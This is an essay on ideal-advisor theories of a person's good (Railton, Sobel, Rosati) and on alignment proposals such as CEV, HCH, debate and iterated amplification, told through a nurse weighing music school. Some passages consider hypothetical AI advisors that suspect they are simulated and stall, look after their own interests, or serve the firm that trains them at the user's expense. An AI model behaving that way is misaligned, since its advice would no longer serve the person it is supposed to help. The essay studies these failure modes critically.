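He considered giving each person their own wish, but thought this was the wrong place to start because the programmers would have to decide permanently who counts as an individual and how individual wishes interact. A collective volition can choose to hand power to individuals later, but the reverse is impossible. Much also depends on those rules. For example, the parents of a six-month-old may want the baby to grow up, but the baby may have no such wish.

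Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), which shares its main title with Yudkowsky's paper, discusses details that the original leaves open. In one variant Tarleton suggests, the system first extrapolates each person separately by correcting their factual beliefs and letting them reflect. The extrapolated people then negotiate a single set of goals for the superintelligence. The nurse's wishes stay more her own this way, because nobody else influences them until her extrapolation is complete. But she also loses whatever she might have learned by growing alongside other people during that process.

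A negotiation also needs a rule for what happens if it fails. In Bostrom's parliamentary model, a randomly chosen participant then gets to decide everything. Thomas Cederborg showed how badly this can go. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, the other 99% would create heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future 0, a random dictator is worth

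0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

to nearly everyone. An empty future would be slightly better, so the 1% could demand the entire future in return for doing no harm. In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the rule.

### When people's wishes don't agree

Yudkowsky insisted that the system must not force agreement. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, it should keep options open. If it finds too little agreement to act on, it should call a programmer or shut down safely, since humanity may not want anything in this sense. Programmers could then try extrapolating further or changing the order of the steps, but only a few times. According to the Arbital article, a dozen attempts would be a bad sign, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

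If someone's wishes don't cohere even after extrapolation, a technique can reasonably end in a safe shutdown. The failure is more awkward for the moral theory that the article pairs with CEV, on which "right" refers to what an extrapolated version of the speaker would want. If the speaker's wishes didn't cohere, "right" would seem to refer to nothing, yet we would still expect torture to be wrong.

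One reason Yudkowsky gave for expecting agreement is that some disputes rest on factual errors, poor thinking, or impulses that people wish they didn't have. He also argued that hatreds cancel out while love adds up. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. This argument works for love of everyone, but two parents who each love their own child may still want the same place at music school.

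Yudkowsky also imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were careful enough to fear their own mistakes. They would advise an atheist building the same system not to trust his present self and to include the whole world in the extrapolation, and they realise that they should follow this advice too. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the two sides as discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition. But in Yudkowsky's telling, the two sides agree only on the procedure, and the programmers still expect it to lead everyone to Islam. The paper itself argues that people have no common volition to uncover, only "our own culture's thick and particularistic morality".

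People could also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky accepted that a selfish majority of 80% might endorse a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He refused to write a list of rights into the system to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. At most, he would appoint a "Last Judge", who looks at the outcome and can only answer yes or no.

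The Arbital article adds further checks. The system also extrapolates what the project's contributors would want and uses that to judge the result for humanity, again with only a yes or a no. If the answer is no, the system extrapolates everyone again but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others if they had the power to. If the second result also fails this check, the system shuts down. These checks would stop some disasters, but they also give the contributors a power that nobody else has. A commenter on the article doubted that "everyone alive today" was an obvious choice of whom to include, since others could argue for including past people, future people or anything else with a volition to extrapolate.

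Recent critics would give up the search for agreement. *Societal and technological progress* classes CEV as "Mistake Theory", roughly the view that people disagree because some of them are mistaken. It applies the label even to careful versions that treat uncertainty about the answer as a reason for caution. *Positive Alignment* has the more immediate aim of supporting, throughout the building and use of AI systems, the different goals that many people and organisations have now. Both approaches are better suited than CEV to a world in which many people build AI systems for many purposes. But the nurse has to choose between two of her own goals, and supporting both doesn't tell her which to give up.

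*Position* keeps part of this approach. It proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them. Accuracy and competence are already part of "knew more" and "thought faster", and developers can check them against the world today without extrapolating what anyone would want. Honesty and lawfulness go beyond CEV. If idealized humanity approved of kind lies, a system following CEV might tell the nurse that she was more talented than she is. The fixed minimum would forbid this no matter what anyone would want on reflection. The system would give her a true estimate of her chances but wouldn't advise her on whether to take the risk.

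## Checking whether the advisor knows what the options are like to live through

Even with an honest estimate of her chances, the nurse wouldn't know what a musician's life is like. Railton's advisor has to know this to be "fully and vividly informed", but Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995) argued that no advisor could know it about every life open to a person. Sobel concluded that the whole approach is unworkable.

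### Why one advisor can't compare every life

Put together, their claims give this argument:

1. An advisor can say which life is best for someone only if it can assess each life accurately and compare them.
2. Nobody can assess certain lives accurately without having lived them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another in an unbiased way.
4. So an advisor who has lived one of these lives can't experience the other as it would be for someone who had lived only that one.
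5. No single point of view therefore allows an accurate comparison of all the lives open to a person.

The nurse knows what it is like to keep a stranger alive at four in the morning, but not what it is like to spend six hours on eight bars of music. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire and wants to choose rationally. Nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire without being one, so Paul asks how such a choice could ever be informed.

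Music school would also change the nurse. After four years she might hear every wrong note at a friend's wedding and feel a week without practice as a loss. If she stayed on the ward, she might come to think of spending six hours practicing eight bars as self-indulgent. Each outlook is part of what it is like to live that life, and she can't fully have both.

Rosati contrasts choosing a life with choosing an ice cream. As Norlin explains her example, someone ends up with the same tastes whether she eats licorice ice cream or peach. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is deciding which sensibilities to cultivate and which to suppress. An advisor that could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that it had no personality of its own left to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor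 is very hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. Shemmer thinks the argument succeeds against Railton's formula as it stands, because comparing the experiences would mean occupying conflicting points of view at the same time.

### Reports, or lives with amnesia in between

An advisor could try to learn what a life is like from reports by people who have lived it. A violinist can say that she feels sick before every audition, and the nurse can compare this with her own nerves before an exam. But if only living a life reveals what it is like, these reports leave out what the advisor needs to know.

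Alternatively, the advisor could live the lives itself. But if it lives them one after another and remembers them all, the earlier lives distort its experience of the later ones. An advisor that has already been a contented nurse for forty years won't dread failing an audition as a young musician would, because it remembers that life can go well without music.

Sobel therefore considered a version with amnesia, which crazy88 and a co-author describe. For the nurse it would work like this:

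1. The advisor lives the musician's life from beginning to end, with no idea that it is an advisor.
2. It forgets that life completely.
3. It lives the life on the ward in the same way, and then every other life open to the nurse.
4. It recovers all the memories at once and decides which life to recommend.

Sobel thought this was the most plausible way for an advisor to get the experience, but he had two objections. One is that when the memories return, the advisor has an outlook that no one in any of the lives had, because it remembers all of them. Suddenly recalling the joy of a first concert, alongside forty years of night shifts and a hundred other careers, may be very unlike feeling that joy at 34 with so much at stake. So the advisor may misjudge the concert even though it lived through it.

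His other objection is that the process might drive the advisor mad. Ten decisions with two options each give the nurse 1,024 possible lives. At fifty years each, the advisor would have 51,200 years of memories. Stipulating that the advisor stays sane may not solve the problem, because crazy88 and the co-author suggest that any advisor similar enough to the nurse to set the standard for her good might go mad. In that case, the stipulation would leave her with no advisor. Murphy quotes a broader remark of Sobel's that supports this worry. Sobel wrote that people can value things as they do largely because of the limitations that the theory removes.

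Loeb makes a more practical version of the argument. Learning enough about every option would take lifetimes, and repeating similar experiences could leave the advisor bored, bitter or indifferent. Amnesia prevents the boredom while the advisor is living each life, because the advisor can't remember similar experiences from earlier lives, but it doesn't obviously help once the advisor remembers them all.

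### Does living a life make someone a better judge of it?

In a comment on crazy88's post, Yudkowsky pointed out that a version of himself who was addicted to heroin would think heroin was a great idea, and that he wouldn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him heroin. The addict is a worse judge of whether to take heroin than someone who has never tried it, even though he knows far better what it is like.

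This doesn't refute Sobel, who claims only that experience is necessary for judging some lives, not that it is sufficient. But it creates another problem for the amnesia model, because an advisor that recovers the memory of being an addict might also recover the craving.

Yudkowsky instead proposed an advisor that surveys the possible lives without living them. It judges them by the person's present values, including how much she now cares about satisfying desires she will acquire later. It knows how badly the addict wants heroin but doesn't share the craving. It also has nothing to forget, so it avoids the problems with amnesia. Yudkowsky admitted that this mostly shifts Sobel's difficulty rather than solving it, because someone still has to work out how to build an advisor that cares about a person's future selves without taking on their desires.

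The nurse's case shows how hard that is. If she goes to music school, she will probably come to love practising. That love could be an educated taste, which should count in favour of going, or it could be closer to a habit she needs to tolerate the life. Deciding which it is would have to rely on her present values, and she has never practised seriously.

A more direct reply is that an advisor can judge a life without living it. Anton Tupa gave this reply in a 2006 dissertation, according to Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which summarizes Sobel's paper and the responses to it. Tupa thought that knowing facts about a life could be enough to assess it perfectly, and he had trouble seeing how knowledge of what something is like could be evaluative "in any important sense".

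Easy cases support him. One of Gwern's readers compared Alice, who spends the only day of her life with a good book, to Bob, who spends his being beaten up by angry baboons. Nobody needs to live both lives to know which is better. Gwern replied that one can also see at a glance that certain computer programs will stop, although Turing proved that no method can settle the question for every program. That seems fair as a point of logic, but another reader noted that "you can't judge lives" would then mean only that we can't make some comparisons. The objection matters to the nurse only if hers is one of them. It may well be, because neither of her possible lives is obviously better and much of the difference between them lies in what she would come to enjoy.

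Even then, she has some evidence about what an unfamiliar life would be like. Zimmerman (2020) responds to the puzzle about transformative choices with a statistical model of how people evaluate things they have never tried. In this model, people combine their past experience and current preferences with what they know about how the world is organised. The nurse has learned difficult manual skills, worked unsocial hours and performed under pressure, and she can infer something about a musician's life from each. But these inferences give her only an estimate, and Sobel's argument is about accurate assessment. The estimate will be worst where the new life resembles nothing she knows.

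### Comparing lives two at a time

Stephen Campbell defended the amnesia model in a 2006 thesis. He conceded that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's delight and a philanthropist's delight at the same moment. But people can't taste chocolate and strawberry separately at the same moment either, and they still know which they prefer. His advisor can return to any life as often as it likes, like someone who wakes from one dream, remembers it vividly and goes back into another.

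It then compares the lives in pairs, giving each life two points for a win and one for a tie. Suppose it can't choose between music and teaching, or between teaching and nursing, but is sure that music is better than nursing. Music gets three points, teaching two and nursing one. The method produces a ranking even though two lives that each tie with a third may not tie with each other.

Campbell's advisor has an easier job than Railton's, though, because it only reports how satisfying each life felt to the person living it, which Campbell treats as a fact about that life, and doesn't say which life to want. He allowed that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and hoped that most people's idealized selves wouldn't want it for them. Ranking the lives by satisfaction is enough for the nurse if she cares only about how her life will feel. But if she also cares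 about being useful, someone has to weigh that against satisfaction, and Rosati's worry about that judge's standpoint applies again.

### Hitchens and the waterboard

AI researchers came across the same problem. Wei Dai had suggested that an AI system could take its goals from idealized people living in a safe, familiar environment where nobody could manipulate them. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that in many situations he would trust the real people in them more than idealized people reasoning from a distance.

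His example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique. Some people offered to waterboard him to see whether he would change his mind, and he quickly did. Undergoing it gave him something that the descriptions hadn't, but it's hard to say what. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, since interrogators wouldn't use it otherwise.

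Christiano replied that idealization doesn't have to prevent people from having experiences. Idealized people can choose whatever experiences they think will best help them reach correct views, including ones that are too expensive or not yet possible for real people. Dai added that they can wait until they find a safe way to have an experience. Shah accepted this and withdrew his claim that he would trust the real people more.

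The reply answers the worry about an advisor who never leaves the library, but two difficulties remain. Shah himself mentioned one, which is that the idealized person might refuse to undergo waterboarding because it is horrible, even though the actual person needs advice from someone who has been through it. An advisor who shares the nurse's dislike of pain has the same reason to skip the worst parts of each life, and those may be the parts the nurse most needs to hear about.

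The other difficulty is that the idealized person has to decide, before having an experience, whether it would improve their views. Hitchens could guess that waterboarding would teach him something. Someone who tried heroin to improve their views might also feel that they had learned a great deal. Dai wasn't sure whether idealized people should discover their values through experience or deliberation, and thought they should start by deliberating about that question. This procedure is sensible, but it means that people who haven't had an experience decide whether it counts.

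Terror seems unlikely to have distorted Hitchens's view of waterboarding as craving distorts an addict's view of heroin. How bad waterboarding is for the victim was part of what he had been judging, and he had underestimated it, so the experience probably made him a better judge. But we can learn little from his case about judging whole lives. His experience was brief and left him recognisably the same man with the same values, so he could compare what he now knew with what he had thought before. After four years of music school, the nurse might not be able to make that comparison.

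### Three ways of not having been there

HCH avoids the troubles with amnesia because each copy of Hugh lives for only a short time. For the same reason, no copy lives a musician's life. If each copy has a day, one could spend it practising scales, or even be waterboarded, but he would then have to put what he had learned into an answer. The Hugh who reads that answer is in much the same position as someone who reads Hitchens's account of being waterboarded.

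Hugh does have one advantage over Hitchens's readers. His answer comes from a copy who had exactly his tastes that morning, so "you would hate this" means more than it would from a stranger. This helps the nurse only if she is Hugh or at least shares his tastes. A day of scales is also a poor guide to the tenth year of them, because by then the copy would have become a different person.

A debate judge learns about experiences only from descriptions, and Alice and Bob may never have experienced anything. The debaters could still know a lot about musicians' lives from thousands of diaries and interviews. Suppose Bob says long hours of practice would make the nurse miserable, and Alice says she would grow to love them. The nurse can't settle this by checking a set of accounts, but she could try practising for four hours a day for a fortnight. Training would rarely allow a two-week pause, but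 when it did, she would gain some real experience with little risk of changing who she is. The trial could show her that she hates practising, but it would be too short to show whether she would still love it at 45.

Extrapolation comes closest to supplying the missing experience, since it can follow the nurse through decades of either life. A system that did so would produce two older versions of her, each of whom knew one life well, and would then need to combine what they know. If it gave one of them the memories of both, Sobel's objections to amnesia would apply. If they wrote to each other, each would depend on reports, as Hugh does. If they voted and traded, as in the parliamentary model, they would avoid both problems, but neither could compare the two lives.

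These women would also be parts of a prediction. If the model is abstract enough not to create a conscious person, nobody has the experience at any stage, and the system only predicts what the nurse would say if she had it. That prediction may be all a developer needs for a training target. But nobody has lived both lives, so a system can check such predictions only against people who have lived one of them.

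### How much an approximate comparison is worth

Gwern answers Sobel by rejecting the requirement that the advisor never err. Any agent, whatever its moral theory, can face a case that it gets wrong, so an argument that rules out every fallible judge of lives would rule out too much. Someone who uses the advisor's verdict as evidence can accept this answer, and will want to know how wrong the advisor is likely to be.

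Suppose we could score each life out of 100 for how good it would be for the nurse. Suppose also that the advisor's estimates of these scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), so about two thirds of the estimates are within 10 points of the truth. If one life is better by *d* points, the advisor picks it with probability Φ(*d*/14.1), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and 14.1 is about 10 × √2.

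| True gap between the lives | Chance that the advisor picks the better one | Average loss from its mistakes | Average loss from tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 56% | 0.9 points | 1 point |
| 10 points | 76% | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| 30 points | 98% | 0.5 points | 15 points |

When the lives are nearly equally good, the advisor is hardly better than a coin flip, but a wrong choice loses little. The advisor almost always picks the better life when the difference is large. The average loss is never much more than 2.4 points, however much better one life is. So an advisor with only a rough idea of what each life is like can still be well worth consulting.

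Errors are harder to accept for someone who gives the verdict a constitutive role, because there is then no other fact for it to approximate. One option is to require less information. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* treats the fully informed version as untenable, but argues that satisfying incompletely informed preferences can still make someone better off, and that how much information they need may vary with the person and the choice. This escapes Sobel's argument, since no one has to live every life. But suppose the nurse would be miserable as a musician for a reason she couldn't have grasped beforehand. If her preference for music was as well informed as the theory requires, the theory seems to imply that choosing music was good for her.

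Another of Gwern's readers suggested that if well-informed versions of the nurse disagree, her two lives may be incomparable. But an advisor could also judge the lives to be tied only because it doesn't know what one of them is like.

The figures in the table also depend on the errors being random. Suppose the system learned about musicians' lives mainly from people who were still musicians at fifty. Those who hated the life had quit, so the system overrates it by 15 points. If the hospital is really 5 points better for the nurse, the system will recommend music school 76% of the time. Consulting more copies of Hugh, or running the extrapolation again, wouldn't help if they all relied on the same musicians.

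## Checking whether the advisor still speaks for the person advised

Suppose the system also hears from the musicians who quit, and its advisor knows exactly what both lives are like. The nurse can still ask why the advisor's opinion should count for her. Rosati raised this question in the same 1995 paper. Taking in everything about every life open to her might turn the nurse into someone very different from the actual nurse, who has to live with the advice.

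Rosati assumes that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, at least when she is calm and has the ordinary information available to her. So if an advisor's wishes determine what is good for the nurse, it should matter to her, as she is now, that the advisor has those wishes. In Norlin's example of how this can fail, a woman freely tells her friends their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand what that is like for them, and this empathy may lead it to want her to stop. But she has no empathy herself, so the advisor's wish may not matter to her. Norlin adds that someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants her to.

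Norlin thinks that whether real people would care what their advisors wanted is an empirical question, and Rosati wasn't sure how far her own argument goes. In passages that Shemmer quotes, she allows that the advisor doesn't have to be the same person, in the ordinary sense, as the one it advises. It can have authority if its point of view addresses the concerns that made us want a wider view. The nurse wants a wider view mostly because she is afraid of regretting her choice. An advisor that tells her which choice she would regret addresses that concern, however much it has changed in other ways. But Rosati also worried that the process might give the advisor repugnant traits, and the nurse would have no way of knowing if it had.

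### Does information change what someone ultimately wants?

The seriousness of the problem depends on how much information changes a person's ultimate ends, the things she wants for their own sake. Railton's advisor gains only knowledge, imagination and skill at choosing means. If these don't change the nurse's ends, she has the same reason to listen to the advisor as to any expert who shares her goals. But then the definition of her good hardly needs the advisor. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, asks why we shouldn't simply define a person's good as whatever would best fulfil her ultimate desires. In the comments, a reader suggests that a large amount of new information could change those desires too, and the post's author reports that Railton said much the same when asked.

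The difficulty doesn't arise in Railton's own example, because Lonnie already wants to feel well and the fluids are just a means to that. Zhuang describes another miserable traveller, David, who doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose David has no feeling for music but would become a fan if he knew more about music, so his idealized self wants him to go. Zhuang argues that this doesn't make the festival good for the actual David, who wouldn't enjoy it.

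This seems too quick, because Railton's advisor has to take David's actual tastes into account and wouldn't send him to an evening he would hate. It would be harder to know what to advise if David would only start to enjoy festivals at his tenth one, and the nurse's position is more like that.

Tubert, in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, sees the opposite problem, that the advisor depends so heavily on the actual person's psychology that its advice can only give her reasons connected with her own motivation. If so, advisors should rarely be alienated from the people they advise. But Tubert's advisor is a more rational version of the person, and becoming more rational may change someone much less than learning everything would.

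The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that full information would require an enormous mind. He imagined "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrored machines and compute something for which Carlsmith has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith can create either this world or one in which happy puppies play in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

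Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process himself, but that doesn't settle whether galaxy Joe has discovered something that matters to Carlsmith or has become an alien who used to be him. If a robot's program stored its goal in one place, we could make the robot cleverer and then check whether its goal had changed. People don't store their goals this way, and their aims are so hard to separate from their beliefs that trying to add only knowledge may change their aims too.

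### What could make the advisor's opinion count

One possible answer is that the advisor developed from the nurse in small steps, each of which preserved most of her memories and concerns. Philosophers call this psychological continuity. The nurse also has it with her own later selves, and it is part of why she pays into a pension for herself at 70.

But small changes add up. If each step preserves 99% of what she cares about and nothing lost comes back, less than 1% of it is left after 500 steps (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A slow slide into addiction is also as continuous as an education. Continuity may explain why she should care what happens to the advisor, but it doesn't explain why she should do what it tells her, just as it doesn't oblige her to obey the woman of 70.

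She could also agree to the process in advance. Rosati objected that full-information theories identify a person with her present motives, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by counting those ideals among her motives. The woman who criticises her friends may wish she had more empathy, and if so, she would have asked for an advisor with empathy.

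People agree to a description of an advisor, which may not prepare them for the advisor they get. When the nurse asked for an advisor who knew more, she was thinking of a better forecast of life at music school, not a passion for mirrored machines. We could ask instead whether she would have agreed if she had understood what would happen. But only an informed version of her can answer that, and we were trying to explain why an informed version's opinion should count. If we let her withdraw her agreement once she sees the result, the advisor could never overrule her, even when she was wrong, but if we don't, we hold her to a promise she made in ignorance.

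Shemmer answers that the advisor must have reasons the person advised could accept. In one example, a man's informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts permit but don't require. The informed self now wants him to convert too, but from his current point of view this would be unreasonable. Shemmer argues that an advisor should give only advice it could justify to the actual person or, failing that, to someone that person has good reason to trust. Without such a justification, the advice becomes an imposition. This requirement would also rule out an odder case from the 2007 post, in which learning every fact about snails somehow gives people an ultimate desire to count blades of grass.

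Lonnie's advisor passes this test because Lonnie's doctor could follow the advisor's reasons, even though Lonnie may know no physiology. Galaxy Joe fails it because neither Carlsmith nor anyone he trusts could follow Galaxy Joe's reasons. A chain of people, each vouching for someone slightly cleverer, might help, but small gaps in understanding can add up just as small changes in character do. A person can also follow a reason without caring about it, as the woman without empathy could understand every word about her friends' feelings and still not care about them.

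Requiring reasons that the nurse or someone she trusts could follow seems the best protection against an advisor that has grown so much it no longer speaks for her. But it also rules out any advice that only a vastly larger mind could understand.

### An advisor that would rather she were dead

Sobel's fourth objection, as crazy88 and the co-author explain it, is that an advisor that has experienced something close to perfection may find the nurse's life so limited that it thinks she would be better off dead. We might feel the same about living with severe brain damage, because we would compare that life with the one we have now, even though someone living it might find plenty to enjoy. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes good for a person, but he worries that the advisor would recommend it because living as she does would be such a loss for the advisor. The two think this problem also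 threatens Personal CEV, and that a vote among several extrapolated selves wouldn't clearly prevent it.

Yudkowsky replied that this advisor, like people, judges outcomes as gains or losses relative to its own position. Such judgments are already inconsistent, so a system that extrapolates someone's wishes must convert those judgments into evaluations of the outcomes themselves. The system would also keep an accurate model of the actual nurse, so it could predict that day shifts would delight her even if her advisor would find them unbearable.

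Suppose the nurse's life is worth 60 points, death 0 and the advisor's life 1,000. Compared with the advisor's life, her life is a loss of 940 and death is a loss of 1,000, so she should live. Death seems better only if the advisor counts her life as a loss but death as no loss, perhaps because nobody would be left to feel it. Scoring every outcome on one scale removes this mistake. A single scale doesn't help if the advisor has come to care only about things that her life doesn't contain, because the advisor may then score her life below zero without comparing it to anything.

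Another commenter thought that such an advisor would naturally recommend raising the nurse to its own level. Some process must have produced the advisor, and it could be repeated on her. But a system that extrapolates her wishes may only predict what she would say after a thousand years of study, which doesn't require the ability to give her those years. She also might not want this. If Rosati is right that the advisor may no longer care about the same things, the nurse could see becoming it as another way of disappearing.

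### The conditional fallacy

Shope (1978) used the name "conditional fallacy" for a mistake he found in the work of several philosophers, including Rawls's definition of "good". The mistake is to define what is true of something by what would be true of it under a certain condition, when meeting that condition would change the answer. For example, someone might say that a fridge light is on if you would see it shining when you opened the door. By that test the light is always on, because opening the door turns it on. The informed cinema-goer is another example. He has no wish to look up the film times, because informing him removed the need we were asking about.

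Asking for advice avoids most of this. The idealization changes the advisor, but the advice is about the actual nurse, who stays as she is.

Some of the problem remains because Railton asks what A+ would want if he were in A's condition. The 2007 post describes a man, A, whose strongest desire is that his mind never decline. If he ever becomes stupider than he was, he wants to die. Railton's idealization need not remove this desire, so A+ may have it too. When A+ imagines being in A's condition, he imagines an enormous decline, and he wants to die. A hasn't declined, but when A+ thinks "stupider than I was", he is comparing A's condition with his own past, not A's.

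The philosopher Liz Harman suggested two repairs, though the post's author wasn't sure how much of the second was his own reconstruction. One is to tie the desire to A, so that A+ wants only that A not become stupider than A is. The other is to ask A+ what he wants, supposing that he is A and always has been. A commenter objected that A+ would then have to set aside the knowledge that makes his advice better. The author replied that A+ can still use all the facts he knows, as long as he doesn't reason from the fact that he knows them. For example, A+ might conclude that A should take a logic course, even though A+ doesn't need one.

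Both repairs seem to work for desires that refer to whoever has them, but neither helps if full information gives A+ entirely new desires, which is the problem Rosati raised.

Perfect knowledge might also stop the advisor from deliberating. Baker points out in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect* that an omniscient agent would know its own brain and the laws of psychology, so it would already be certain what it was going to do. Baker argues that nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something while certain of the outcome, so a perfectly rational omniscient agent is impossible. Baker is arguing against any theory that explains all practical reasons by appeal to such an agent, and leaves open whether the argument affects narrower theories, such as Railton's account of a person's good. The argument doesn't apply to HCH or debate, because nobody in them is omniscient.

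### When the advisor has concerns of its own

The conditional fallacy takes two forms in AI schemes, and Christiano accepts that it may be impossible to avoid them entirely. Vladimir Slepnev noticed one of them: an idealized person may conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. Suppose a system predicts what the nurse would say after thinking for a thousand years in a quiet room. Perhaps by the age of 150, the nurse in the prediction will notice that something is odd. She will then care more about who wants her answer and what will happen to her after she gives it than about music school, and she might delay answering.

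Wei Dai noticed that if selfishness is among the values people would settle on, an idealized person may look after themselves instead of the person they are supposed to advise. A somewhat selfish nurse would have a somewhat selfish advisor, and when that advisor thinks about what is best for "me", it means itself, in the quiet room, rather than the nurse.

Harman's first repair solves this in theory by stipulating that the advisor's selfish desires refer to the actual nurse. But a designer who relies on a prediction of what a real person would do can't stipulate what that person means by "me". Christiano's later design puts the hypothetical people in ordinary surroundings, which makes them less likely to suspect anything. However, no single person gets a thousand years to think, and the people still have ordinary self-interest.

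### How the built advisors fare

Every copy in an HCH tree is Hugh on an ordinary day, with his usual tastes and empathy, not a vastly enlarged mind. If the nurse takes Hugh's place, she needn't worry that the copy at the top has become someone else. The copy also has little reason to look down on her life, since it remembers living it. If someone ran the tree with detailed simulations, a copy might well suspect that it was simulated, but in iterated amplification the model learns from the answers of a real person with an ordinary life outside the task.

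The tree as a whole can still be strange, since it may reach a conclusion that none of its copies fully understands. Shemmer asks for someone the nurse trusts who could see why she should accept the advice. The tree contains a billion people she trusts, but each sees only a tiny part of the reason. That may be enough for advice about means, since patients take drugs without expecting any single person to understand everything from the chemistry to the clinical trial.

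The copy at the top still has the nurse's tastes, so it would refuse to recommend mirrored machines for their own sake. But it might recommend them if the other copies reported that the machines were the best way to get something she values, because it couldn't check their reasoning.

In debate, the nurse can be the judge. She then reaches the verdict herself, having heard the reasons for it, so she has little cause to feel that a stranger is speaking for her. But the debaters can't persuade her with anything she is unable to appreciate. If the woman who criticises her friends judges a debate about whether to keep doing so, one side could describe their hurt feelings perfectly and still lose. The nurse also loses the advantage of judging for herself if she just asks the trained system, because she then gets an answer that it learned to give by persuading other people.

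Extrapolation is the method most likely to produce an advisor who no longer speaks for the person, since it works by changing the person. Some features of CEV help. It considers the nurse's own wishes about how to extrapolate her, so she has approved some of the changes. Yudkowsky also measures a result's distance by how hard it would be to explain to the actual person, which is close to Shemmer's test. A designer could refuse to act on any result beyond a certain distance, and galaxy Joe would be far beyond it. But a strict limit would also exclude some good advice. A slave owner in 1800 might have needed a very long explanation of what he would think about slavery on reflection.

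### When the tree idealizes someone else

The nurse has taken Hugh's place in the tree so far, but Christiano doesn't expect this to be usual. In iterated amplification, he distinguishes overseers, who train the system to reason, from users, who use the finished system to get what they really want. He usually pictures the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. Better training for overseers can make the system's reasoning safer, but overseers can't replace users, because the system is supposed to find out what the users want.

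In this arrangement, the tree contains copies of the engineer but not of the nurse. The copies consider a question about her, such as what the system should do to help her. Their verdict is what the engineer would think about that question after vast deliberation.

The nurse may not mind, because she doesn't expect a careers adviser to be a version of herself. But she does need one who knows a lot about her and is on her side, and idealizing the engineer guarantees neither. Christiano expects the system to serve its users imperfectly because engineers' motives are imperfect, much as with other technologies. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that company policy would also limit the help. For example, the system wouldn't tell a customer how to hack into a bank. That limit is sensible, but others might not be. If the music school paid the company for every student it sent, the engineer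 could spend the long deliberation working out how to recruit the nurse.

Under ideal-advisor theories, an engineer's wishes cannot make music school good for the nurse, so his verdict is at most evidence about what is good for her.

### Leaving the decision to her

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes an advisor that does not idealize anyone. This exploratory note, whose author calls its conclusions very tentative, drafts text for the documents in which developers specify how their AI systems should behave. The system should be an advisor, "not a decision-maker". It should ask questions when it needs to know more, point out options the user has missed, and mention biases that anyone in her position might have. If the decision is unusually important, it can ask whether she should be making it quickly or alone. When it disagrees, it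 should briefly say why and then help her anyway, unless helping would be harmful.

One of the note's examples resembles the nurse's case. A product manager at a bank feels an itch to do something else and wonders about starting a company. In the suggested dialogue, the system describes several options and asks what is behind the itch. When the user mentions monotony and a wish for more meaningful work, the system warns that a start-up may not solve either problem and asks what meaningful work would look like. If the nurse had this conversation, the night shifts would probably come up early. The author also tried the scenarios on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and judged from a few conversations that they often went straight into a detailed analysis of the question as the user had put it.

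Rosati's question matters less for this kind of advisor, because the nurse hears its reasons and can ignore them. The draft lets the system have its own view of what is good for her and for society. If it raises something that doesn't bear directly on her question, it has to say so openly. Galaxy Joe would have trouble following these rules, because he could tell her that he disagreed but couldn't explain why.

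An idealized nurse does reappear in the test for whether the system should challenge how a user has framed her question. The system should consider whether she would thank it, "either now or in hindsight". Suppose it asks the nurse whether she is just tired of night shifts, and she ends up staying at the hospital on day shifts. At 60, as a senior nurse, she may well be grateful. If it had instead asked what she would most regret never trying, she might have gone to music school, and as a musician she might be just as grateful.

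## Checking whether arguments inform the advisor or only change it

The nurse might decide to go to music school because of a well-timed question, even if she learned nothing new from it. Idealized deliberation includes many questions, facts and arguments that can change what someone wants. Some of these changes correct a mistake, but others may not.

### Brandt's test and two objections

Richard Brandt's 1979 test for desires doesn't separate arguments that inform the advisor from arguments that only change it. The person goes over the relevant facts again and again, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, in a process Brandt called "cognitive psychotherapy". A desire is rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (Brandt, quoted in Loeb). According to Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the person may draw on the science of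 the day, other facts that public evidence supports, and the principles of logic. The test uses no value judgments, so nobody has to decide beforehand which desires are good.

But on Brandt's account, information is relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire, so the test can show that a desire changed without showing that the change was a correction. Suppose the nurse spends every evening for a year accurately picturing how her patients died. By the end she feels nothing when a patient dies, because she has grown used to picturing death. Her concern for patients has failed the test, although she has learned nothing that counts against it. If she had spent those evenings picturing the applause at concerts she really would give, she might have come to crave applause in the same way.

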